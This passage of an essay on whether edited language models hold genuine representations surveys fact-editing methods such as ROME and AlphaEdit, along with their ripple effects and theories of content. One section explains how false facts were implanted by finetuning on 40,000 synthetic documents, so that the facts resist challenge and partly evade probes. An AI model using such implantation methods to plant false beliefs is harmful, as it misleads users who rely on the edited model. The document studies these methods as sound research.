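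They then treat the second half of such an MLP as a store of keys and values. The first half turns the incoming vector into a list of neuron activations, the key *k*. A weight matrix *W* turns the key into the MLP's output, the value *v* = *Wk*. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researchers need two vectors:

- The key *k*\* identifies the subject. They put about 50 short random texts in front of the tower's name, record the key at its last token each time, and take the average.
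- The value *v*\* should yield the false answer. They replace the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the model gives "Rome" a high probability. A second term in the objective keeps the predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.

Up to this point the method only edits activations. ROME makes the effect last by replacing *W* with

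$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix *C*, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, records which keys are common. The added term is called "rank one" because it is one column of numbers times one row. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. Of all the matrices that do this, the new one changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by total squared error.

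### What happens to other facts

The formula also determines what happens to every other key *k* that reaches the same layer:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction measures how similar *k* is to the edited key. Take a case with two dimensions in which *C* is the identity matrix, so that it drops out. Let the tower's key be (1, 0), its old output (2, 0) and its new output (0, 3). The edit then adds (−2, 3) to the tower's output, and other keys receive a share of that:

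| Key | Share of the change | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | (−2, 3) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | (−1.2, 1.8) |
| (0, 1) | 0% | (0, 0) |

The edit affects other facts according to how similar their keys are to the tower's, whether or not the facts are logically related. Suppose the Louvre's key is (0.6, 0.8). Its output then changes 60 per cent as much as the tower's, even though moving the tower would not move the museum. Now suppose the key for the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands, is (0, 1). Its output doesn't change, so the model can still place the tower at the end of the park.

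Real edits are consistent with this. Meng and colleagues found that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits. The reversed sentence starts with a different name and therefore has a different key. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five editing methods on GPT-J and found that facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key. They treat this as a correlation because they did not vary the keys.

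In a real model *C* is not the identity matrix, and it helps limit how much the edit affects other names. Suppose the first number in a key is large for nearly every name and the second is specific to one subject. Let the edited key be (1, 1) and another name's key be (1, 0). With the identity matrix, the other name would receive half the change. If *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first number is usually large, the other name receives only 0.01/1.01 of the change, or about 1 per cent.

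### What the usual scores measure

Researchers usually judge such an edit by three scores. Meng and colleagues defined versions of them for CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the false answer is more probable than the true one.
- The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to reworded prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Paris, for which the true answer remains more probable.

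| GPT-J | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary further training on the false fact | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The unedited model in the first row is the baseline for the others, and it scores 17 points short of 100. Hernandez and colleagues report a similar specificity for ROME, 79.1, and infer that it changes facts about related subjects 21 per cent of the time. If their score works like the one in the table, that is an overestimate, because part of the shortfall exists before any edit.

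Further training teaches the model to give the new answer almost everywhere, whereas ROME mostly confines it to the intended subject. An edit can also change more than a single word of the model's output. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister.

Passing all three tests does not show that the model represents a changed state of affairs, because the bare link from name to answer that sceptics suspect would pass them too. Such a link would make the false answer more likely on both the original prompt and the paraphrases, which keep the subject's name, and would not affect prompts about other buildings. None of the tests measures what else would have to be different if the tower stood in Rome, such as which country a visitor has to travel to.

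Small changes of wording can make an edited model get even the edited fact wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied nine editing methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then tested the edited models on negated prompts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On three datasets, the models completed 52 to 89 per cent of these prompts with the implanted answer, contradicting the edit. On the fourth, the rate was only 4 to 8 per cent, although the paper describes a complete collapse on all four.

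This test needs a comparison with facts the model learned in training. If an unedited model also completes the negated sentence with "French", the problem is how it handles "not", and the edited fact is no worse than the original. The reverse experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers built edits from the negated statement, "is not English", then gave the models the prompt without "not". On the dataset based on CounterFact, the models completed it with "English" in 76 to 86 per cent of cases.

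The design of these methods makes such results likely. In these models, the activation at the last token of a name depends only on that token and the ones before it. The words "is" and "is not" come afterwards, so the edited layer receives the same key and outputs the same value in both cases, and any difference has to arise in later layers. The negation test therefore checks whether those layers use the inserted value as they would use a fact about a mother tongue, or whether the value simply pushes them towards one word.

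Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the implanted statement was true or false. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, edited with the method AlphaEdit, gave the false answer after 86 per cent of the CounterFact edits but judged the implanted statement true after only 31 per cent. A model that had simply registered a new fact should not show such a gap.

### The leading editors in 2025 and 2026

ROME changes one fact at a time, and repeated use can severely degrade a model. Its successors keep the idea of keys and values but limit the damage in different ways. MEMIT, from the same group as ROME, spreads each change over several layers and inserts many facts at once. *AlphaEdit* (2024) constrains each update to leave the outputs for a sample of existing knowledge unchanged, and this constraint has made it the usual standard of comparison.

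In the two-dimensional example, protecting the Louvre's key (0.6, 0.8) completely requires changing the row in the update from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75). The tower still receives the full change, and the Louvre receives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But the Champ de Mars, which the simple edit left alone, now receives −75 per cent of the change. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it usually has room for a less harmful update, but the guarantee covers only the sampled keys. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit reduced Qwen3's scores in mathematics and programming to almost zero when the sample came from Wikipedia text, while a different sample kept them close to their original level.

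Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, narrowed the key and the target instead. Their method removes from the key whatever most names have in common, and changes the activation only along two directions, one that favours the new answer and one that favours the old. For prompts about similar subjects, 81 per cent of the effect of AlphaEdit's update at the first edited layer came through the shared part of the key, compared with 2 per cent for SUIT. The effect on specificity was large. The table gives results after 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, counting only facts that the model had known:

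| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.2 | 74.0 | 28.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| SUIT | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

Other recent methods build on the same base. Huang and colleagues plan the target values for a fact and its neighbours together, and cancel an edit when the planned values don't produce the intended answers. *MetaKE* (2026) refines the target with feedback from later layers. WISE instead keeps edited knowledge in a side memory and leaves the main memory for what the model learned in training, according to *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026).

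No single test ranks all of these methods. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding comparison in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They let the models write freely and had another model judge whether the answers had the right meaning. As edits accumulated, most weight-editing methods, including ROME, fell to almost zero on every score. AlphaEdit was the steadiest. With it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer in 69 per cent of cases, and in 56 per cent when the prompt was paraphrased. The comparison did not include SUIT.

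Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the collapse comes from shifts along directions in which a layer's activations hardly vary. A shift of 0.1 is negligible where activations normally vary by 10, but it is a hundred times the normal range where they vary by 0.001. Correlations support this explanation for MEMIT and ROME but not for AlphaEdit. If it is right, accumulated weight edits produce the kind of off-distribution activations that make activation edits hard to interpret.

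SCR stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In one comparison, it outperformed every method that edits weights. On a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, it gave the new answer in 90 per cent of cases after a long series of edits, compared with 46 per cent for AlphaEdit. SCR may be the better tool for keeping a model up to date, but it does not implant a false internal state because it changes the input, as giving an Othello model a different list of moves would.

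### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as support for their view that these layers store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME works better where a fact appears to be stored. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured at several layers how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored activations around that layer, and how much ROME could raise the false answer's probability by editing there. If edits work by overwriting a fact where it is stored, then at a given layer, facts with more recovered probability should also be easier to edit.

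The tracing results did not predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Part of the reason may be that ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation to explain. With other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the layer explained much less, but tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

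Causal tracing identified the right token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the name than elsewhere, but it does not predict which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This is compatible with part of the original hypothesis, because Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact.

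The weights that ROME edits may not be where the model stored the original fact, because ROME may add a new source for the answer and leave the old one in place. A library could do something similar by slipping a correction into an encyclopedia in front of the entry on the Eiffel Tower. Readers who met the slip first would say that the tower is in Rome, although the entry would still put it in Paris. Ren and colleagues observed that edited reasoning models sometimes produce the new answer as the next word and then return to the old fact as they reason, as we would expect if the old source survived.

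In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted a technique for training a model's behaviour to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one case where edits seemed to give strong evidence for a location, the best edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. This conclusion applies most directly to methods that search for whatever produces the desired output, as ROME does when it looks for *v*\*. It applies less to Othello edits that use a linear probe, because the probe was trained without using the model's outputs.

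The activation at the last token of the subject's name is a better candidate for the vehicle than any particular set of weights, because causal tracing, REMEDI and ROME all found large effects there. But the argument from edits also requires researchers to set this activation to the value that normally goes with the false situation. In Othello, a probe trained on real boards supplies that value. ROME's search for *v*\* accepts any vector that makes "Rome" probable, whether or not it resembles the outputs for buildings that really are in Rome, such as the Colosseum. Researchers could compare the two directly. If *v*\* shared a component with the values for many Roman buildings, and that component alone were enough to change the answer, there would be much better reason to say that the edit makes the model represent the tower as being in Rome, rather than just changing the next word it predicts.

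## Does a language model draw the consequences of an implanted fact?

Most weight edits do far worse on ripple tests, which check the facts that follow from an edit, than on the edited fact itself.

### One edit and six checks

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a large set of such tests called RippleEdits. One of their examples of a far-reaching edit moves Rome from Italy to France. The Colosseum would then be in France, and they expect the language spoken in Rome to change as well. RippleEdits itself stays within two steps of the edited fact and has six kinds of check:

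| Check | What should hold after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow from the relation's own rules change | France contains Rome |
| Compositionality I | The new fact combines with facts about the new answer | The capital of Rome's country is Paris |
| Compositionality II | The new fact combines with facts that lead to the subject | The city where the Colosseum stands is in France |
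| Subject aliasing | The new fact holds under the subject's other names | The Eternal City is in France |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question survive | Prince gains a new sibling, but Tyka Nelson is still his sister |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject survive | Rome is still on the Tiber |

The Preservation example uses Prince because a city normally has only one country.

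Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself, and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Three editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, averaged 38 to 66 per cent across the six checks. Aliasing scores, which never fell below 86.8 per cent, raised those averages. With GPT-2, ROME scored about 38 per cent on both kinds of two-step question and 27 per cent on logical generalisation. It also corrupted most of the unrelated facts about the same subject, scoring only 38 per cent on relation specificity.

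The researchers then sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and method. After ROME edits to LLaMA, only about a fifth of the failures repeated the old fact. In 45 per cent the model avoided answering, using words such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. The survival of the old fact elsewhere in the weights can therefore explain only some of the failures. More often, the edit disrupted the old answer without producing a consistent new one.

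### Newer editors, similar gaps

Those results are from 2023. Park and colleagues later ran the same checks on 100 single edits about popular subjects, with these scores in per cent:

| Check | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
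| Preservation | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

The zeros probably arise because these editors change what certain layers output for a particular name, and a question about the city where the Colosseum stands does not contain the word "Rome". The edit can take effect only if the model works out "Rome" early enough for the edited layers to respond to it. Still, three scores of exactly zero from 100 edits should be treated with caution, since MEMIT averaged 39 per cent on such questions with GPT-2 in 2023. MEMIT also scored above 90 per cent on aliases then. If an edit fails when a question uses another name for Rome, the edit itself is poor, so its other low scores are weak evidence about inference.

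In 2026, Huang and colleagues measured wanted and unwanted changes separately in GPT-J. Averaged over five editing methods, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed the same became wrong. AlphaEdit had higher rates of both, at 66.8 and 71.2 per cent. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a wanted change requires one particular answer, while any wrong answer counts as damage. Still, an editing method that corrupts most of the neighbouring facts it should leave alone does not give the model a consistent picture of a slightly different world.

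These rates vary from one edit to the next, and Huang and colleagues found several correlations with that variation. Wanted changes were more common where pre-training had left two facts tending to change together, and damage was more common where the facts to be preserved lay close to one another inside the model. A related fact was more likely to change correctly when its key was moderately close to the edited fact's key, but very close keys could make it harder to give the two facts different new answers. The same paper reports higher ripple scores, up to 72 per cent for logical generalisation in Llama 3, but every method in that comparison also edited the neighbouring facts, so the scores do not measure inference alone.

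### Spread follows shared weights

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for something that predicts which facts will change after an edit. They started from the observation that direct edits usually succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, while success on ripple questions, which test the edit's consequences, rarely exceeds 50 per cent.

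Their explanation concerns the weights on which each fact depends. For a question *q* and an answer *a*, the gradient lists how quickly the answer's probability rises as each weight increases. Two facts depend on similar weights if their gradients point in similar directions, so Qin and colleagues took the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

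Here θ stands for the weights, *x* is the edited fact and *y* a related one. A short calculation shows why the angle should matter. If an edit moves the weights by a small step η along the first gradient, *g* with subscript *x*, the probability of the second answer changes by about

$$\eta\, g_x \cdot g_y = \eta\, |g_x|\,|g_y|\cos(g_x, g_y)$$

Nothing in this expression depends on whether the first fact implies the second.

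Suppose an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, and the model is then asked which language he speaks. Let the edit's gradient be (1, 0) and the step 0.1. If the gradient for answering "Arabic" is (0.28, 0.96), the edit raises that answer's probability by 0.028. If the gradient for answering "Syria", which is not a language, is (0.8, 0.6), the edit raises that answer's probability by 0.08, almost three times as much. These numbers are invented, but Qin and colleagues found this kind of error in real models. The models gave the edited answer to questions about other matters, and the gradient for that answer was much closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for the right answer was.

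In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, the correlation between gradient similarity and success on ripple questions reached 0.85. ROME and MEMIT do not take plain gradient steps, so the calculation only roughly describes what they do. Qin and colleagues also did not establish that gradient similarity causes an edit to spread to related facts.

After the edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", which contradicts the edit. The gradients for the original statement and its negation were very similar, and the probability of the edited answer rose at nearly the same rate for both. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had almost nothing in common, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

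### Why this favours the shallow-association view

Successful Othello edits were consistent with the model having either a representation of the board or a complete set of line detectors, but here the analogous views predict different results. If an edit changed a representation of DiCaprio's citizenship, the later layers should treat "is" and "is not" differently, and treat English and Chinese alike. The observed results are much what we would expect if the edit only made one word more likely wherever the model uses certain weights.

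These models often drew the right consequences when they read the false fact instead of receiving it as an edit, which suggests that poor inference alone doesn't explain their failures after editing. When Cohen and colleagues put "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question, LLaMA scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than it did when edited with ROME.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, went further and added five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. On questions that take two to four steps, they report the following accuracy in per cent:

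| Model | ROME | New fact in the prompt | New fact with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 18.1 | 67.2 | 81.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.2 | 20.6 | 87.3 |

The worked examples came from the same collection as the test questions, and a model passed if it answered any one of three similar questions correctly, so the scores in the last column are generous. On RippleEdits with GPT-J, the worked examples did no better than ROME (47.5 against 48.4 per cent). Even so, both models could often reason from a false premise through several steps. Prompts do not implant a state, but given these results, a general inability to reason is a poor explanation for the failures of weight edits.

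### Forty thousand documents about a false world

ROME and its successors insert a short statement about one subject. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether a fuller treatment would produce something more like a belief. They wrote 24 false facts and described, in several paragraphs each, a world in which the fact is true. The descriptions included background, supporting reasons and possible implications. The facts fall into four groups by plausibility:

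| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

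The researchers then used three methods to implant the facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective. For mechanistic editing, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document finetuning, they had a language model write 40,000 documents set in the false world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained Llama further on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

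They measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. It has three parts: generality, robustness and internal representations.

To test generality, the researchers asked models for things that the false fact should affect only indirectly. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear answers. Prompting and document training both led models to apply the false facts in such answers, though they worked less well for egregious errors. Some effects were only distantly related to the implanted fact. For example, the false law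 of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often establishing one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, sometimes citing supporting details from the false world. Extra reasoning made little difference in a test on Qwen3-32B with six of the facts and up to 1,200 reasoning tokens. This result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the model rarely reversed its first conclusion, whether true or false.

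The third measure was a probe, which Slocum and colleagues trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and then applied to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe classified most of the false statements as true and the true statements they replaced as false. But the prompted models readily gave up the same facts, so a probe classifying a statement as true is not enough to show a lasting belief.

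A stricter test checked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics at a time, testing each probe on the remaining topic. The probes identified most of the false facts. Training on synthetic documents hid only the most plausible ones, namely all the events after the end of the model's training data and three of the five from before it. The difference need not mean that the model disbelieved the false facts, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected traces of those words.

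Implanted facts that were egregiously false remained fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the same law as false when asked to criticise a text.

The documents may have worked better than AlphaEdit because they were varied. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of the same description generalised less well. Variety plausibly helps because each kind of document uses the fact differently, so training has to change whatever the model relies on in each setting. AlphaEdit, by contrast, changes a few layers' outputs for particular names. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so what the model learned earlier is still there when a user challenges the new fact.

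### Does this success support the test?

Slocum and colleagues' results show that a false fact in a language model can be more than a link between a name and an answer. They give much less support to the argument from edits, which requires researchers to change one state and leave the rest alone, because training on 80,000 documents can change many states. When the trained model writes code that sets an oven to 450°F, it may be using a single record of the right temperature, or training may have separately changed how it handles recipes, oven settings and safety rules. The descriptions on which the documents were based also included implications of each fact, so the model may have read some consequences instead of inferring them.

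Two additions would make the experiment more relevant. Researchers could remove every training document that mentions a particular consequence, such as oven maintenance, and see whether the model's answers about it still change. They could also look for a state that encodes the baking temperature in the retrained model and set it back to 350°F with an activation edit. If the model's recipes, code and budget estimates all returned to normal, that one state would account for all of them, but if only the recipes did, the model would be relying on several separate records of the temperature.

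### What should follow from one false fact?

Ripple tests rely on the assumption that someone knows the right answers, which Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) question in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs on learning something new, and point out that one new fact rarely settles what else is true.

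Suppose someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed method for ranking these possibilities. Two rational people can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence because their background beliefs differ. Some edits are so strange that nobody can list their consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes with no source or context to help interpret it.

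This objection undermines some of the examples above. Romans would probably speak French if Rome had been French for centuries, but they would still speak Italian if Italy had ceded the city to France last year. The edit does not specify which of these histories is true, so a model that answers "Italian" has not clearly made a mistake. Likewise, an American actor who became a Syrian citizen would still speak English.

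But the objection hardly applies to the clearest failures. No background belief makes "Syria" the right completion of "is not a citizen of" for a Syrian citizen. If Rome is in France and the Colosseum is still in Rome, the Colosseum is in France, however Rome came to be there. All three editors scored zero on questions of that form.

Hase and colleagues also built a setting in which they could calculate an answer key. They trained a small transformer, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about a partly invented world in which some facts make others more likely. Where people studied, for example, affects their probable occupation. A Bayesian model then calculates how confident a rational reasoner should be before and after an edit. For occupations its rule is

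$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school})$$

The probability of each school is its share of the sentence count, after adding one to every school's count so that none is zero. Suppose there are two schools, and 80 per cent of students at the first become architects, compared with 10 per cent at the second. If nine sentences place a woman at the first school and none place her at the second, the chance that she attended the first is 10/11, and the chance that she is an architect is about 74 per cent. An edit that counts as 1,000 sentences for the second school raises the chance that she went there to 1001/1011, or 99 per cent, so the chance that she is an architect should fall to about 11 per cent.

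Hase and colleagues edited a language model by briefly training a small set of weights on the new fact. They looked at cases where an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question. After the edit, the model always gave the new answer about the edited fact, but its answers to the related questions matched the answer key in only 1 per cent of cases, down from 97 per cent before the edit.

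The Bayesian model used by Hase and colleagues only partly answers the complaint about missing answer keys. It works out a person's occupation from their school alone, although the small transformer was also trained on sentences that stated the occupation directly. A reasoner who gave weight to those sentences might keep the old occupation after learning about a different school. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could choose another Bayesian model. Their model also has the dependencies between facts built in. The transformer did not seem to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so it was a poor candidate for drawing consequences.

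### A poor edit or missing content?

A second reply to the critics is that the consequences do fail to appear, but that the edit is the cause. If someone changes an encyclopedia's entry for Rome to say that the city is in France, the entry for the Colosseum will still place the building in Italy, and both entries will still have content.

Language models may store many facts separately. A model can learn that the Colosseum is in Italy from sentences that say so, without working it out from the location of Rome. Cohen and colleagues use only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, but it could have answered them from memory. Hase and colleagues add that ordinary training does little to teach a model to revise its beliefs, because the training text does not change over time. A few more training steps on one sentence may therefore leave related facts unchanged. By contrast,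 Othello-GPT's later layers have to compute the legal moves afresh in each position, so a changed disc can affect all of them.

The same model failed to carry a false fact into its other answers after an AlphaEdit edit but succeeded after document training, which suggests that whether a model draws the consequences of a fact depends partly on how the fact was implanted.

However, a defender who uses this reply cannot count an edit's success on the edited sentence as evidence for content if the edit was too poor for its failures to count against content. The defender also needs a way to identify good edits without using the ripple score. Otherwise the defender could blame every failure on a bad edit while still counting every success as evidence for content, and no result could count against the theory. Harding's conditions offer one such standard. Before asking about the Colosseum, a researcher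 could check whether good probes give the same readings for Rome's edited state as for the states for French cities, and whether probes for Rome's other properties give the same readings as before the edit. Ripple scores for edits that passed these checks would be much better evidence for either side.

### Having content and being a belief

Suppose an edited model answers that Rome is in France, that the Colosseum is in Rome, and that the Colosseum is in Italy. It would be odd to say that the model believes all three. It does not follow that the states behind the answers have no content. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, help to separate these questions. They propose four standards for treating a representation of truth inside a language model as a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

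- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to be right.
- Coherence: it is roughly consistent across logically related sentences and different wordings of the same claim.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

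Herrmann and Levinstein compare their criteria for belief with Harding's criteria for representation. Their accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's Information, and the two versions of Use are similar. They consider Harding's separate misrepresentation criterion redundant, because anything that represents truth could assign a claim the wrong truth value. Harding has no counterpart to coherence or uniformity, so a state could meet Harding's criteria for representing something and still fall well short of being a belief.

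Most ripple tests measure coherence. A low score is good evidence that the model does not believe that Rome is in France, but weaker evidence that the edited state has no content. Accuracy is not a special problem for implanted facts, because it applies to the model's representations as a whole, and one false item among many true ones lowers overall accuracy very little.

By these standards, the false baking temperature comes fairly close to a belief. It affects the model's code and estimates, survives challenges, and is classified as true by a probe trained on other subjects. The false law of gravity does worse because whether the model accepts it depends on the form of the question. Hase and colleagues suggest a possible reason. A language model may be more like a simulator of many authors than a single believer, so an edit could change what it writes as one author but not as another.

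A defender can less easily dismiss a failure on negation as a failure of coherence. A state that represents DiCaprio as a Syrian citizen should make "Syria" less likely after "DiCaprio is not a citizen of". If it makes "Syria" more likely, the later layers are not using it as information about citizenship, and the edit also fails Harding's Use criterion. This conclusion would not hold for a model that makes the same mistake with facts it learned in ordinary training.

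## What would the implanted state be true or false of?

A false state has to be false about something. Researchers usually describe Othello-GPT's state for d5 as being about the disc on that square, but the state also depends on the moves in the game and affects which moves the network predicts. Suppose an edit turns d5 white after f5, f6, e6, f4:

| Possible subject | Content of the edited state | Accurate? |
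|---|---|---|
| The disc on d5 | d5 is white | no |
| The moves so far | White has captured d5, and Black has not retaken it | no |
| The legal next moves | c4 and c5 are legal, d3 and f3 are not | no |
| The statistics of transcripts | Lists like this one continue with c4 or c5, never with d3 or f3 | no |
| A mixture | d5 is white, or someone has edited the network | yes |

The edited state is false on the first four readings, so showing that an edit produces a falsehood would not tell us what the falsehood is about. On the last reading, the state is true and the edit has not produced an error.

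### The disjunction problem

The last row illustrates a serious difficulty that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that dogs normally cause, but that a horse causes once in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, the content of this one is "a dog, or a horse in poor light". The state is then accurate, and we can't say, as we would like to, that it misrepresents the horse as a dog. Dogs also cause the state through reflected light and an image on the retina, and causation alone doesn't determine which link in that chain the state represents.

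More data can settle some of these questions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet might have represented bridges in general or famous landmarks, so its discoverers also tested how specific it was. They could do this because there are other bridges to test it on, but more data cannot separate two candidates that always occur together.

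Theories of content based on information have trouble with such pairs. Goldstein and Levinstein give Fred Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that p if the probability of p is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. In Othello the moves fix the board, so a state that guarantees a black disc on d5 also guarantees that the moves so far leave a black disc there. Information alone therefore doesn't determine which of the two the state represents. Dretske's theory is more useful against the mixed reading, because it ties content to the information a state carries at the end of a learning period, and no one edited Othello-GPT's activations while it learned.

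On theories based on function, what a state represents depends on what it did that made training keep it. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past, but the habit survived because most of those things were flies. On Shea's account of task success, the frog's task is to catch flies, and it fails if it catches a pellet. In Othello-GPT, the state for d5 helped prediction because later layers could combine it with the states of other squares, and this works only if its value matches the disc. This is a reason to think the state represents the disc rather than the legal moves, since d5 alone doesn't make any move legal, but it is no reason to prefer the disc to the moves that put it there.

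Another family of theories appeals to structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things they represent. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to excite each other, and some models of route planning use that pattern. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such correspondences are too easy to find. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. A correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it, which means that the system's processing is sensitive to the internal relations and its success depends on how well they match their target.

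Williams also notes that language models' activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities among the colours. The way people use colour words mirrors those similarities too, so the models may be exploiting only the pattern in the text. The same doubt applies to Othello. The probe vectors for neighbouring squares lie close together, which could reflect either the layout of the board or the fact that neighbouring discs often change colour in the same capture. Flipping one disc doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it leaves the relations among the squares' vectors unchanged.

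### Empty squares and played moves

The best evidence for reading the state as being about moves is how Othello-GPT works out which squares are empty. Attention heads in its first layer can copy information about a move to later positions. Nanda and colleagues used only the network's weights to calculate the vector each head would write for a given move. They then compared it with the linear probe's "empty" direction for the same square, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The average for the best-matching head on each of the 60 playable squares was −0.862, which corresponds to an angle of about 150 degrees.

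The "empty" direction is thus almost the opposite of a signal that someone has played the move, and "nobody has played here" describes it at least as well as "this square is empty". Discs never leave the board in ordinary Othello, so a playable square is empty exactly when nobody has played there, and ordinary games can't distinguish the two descriptions.

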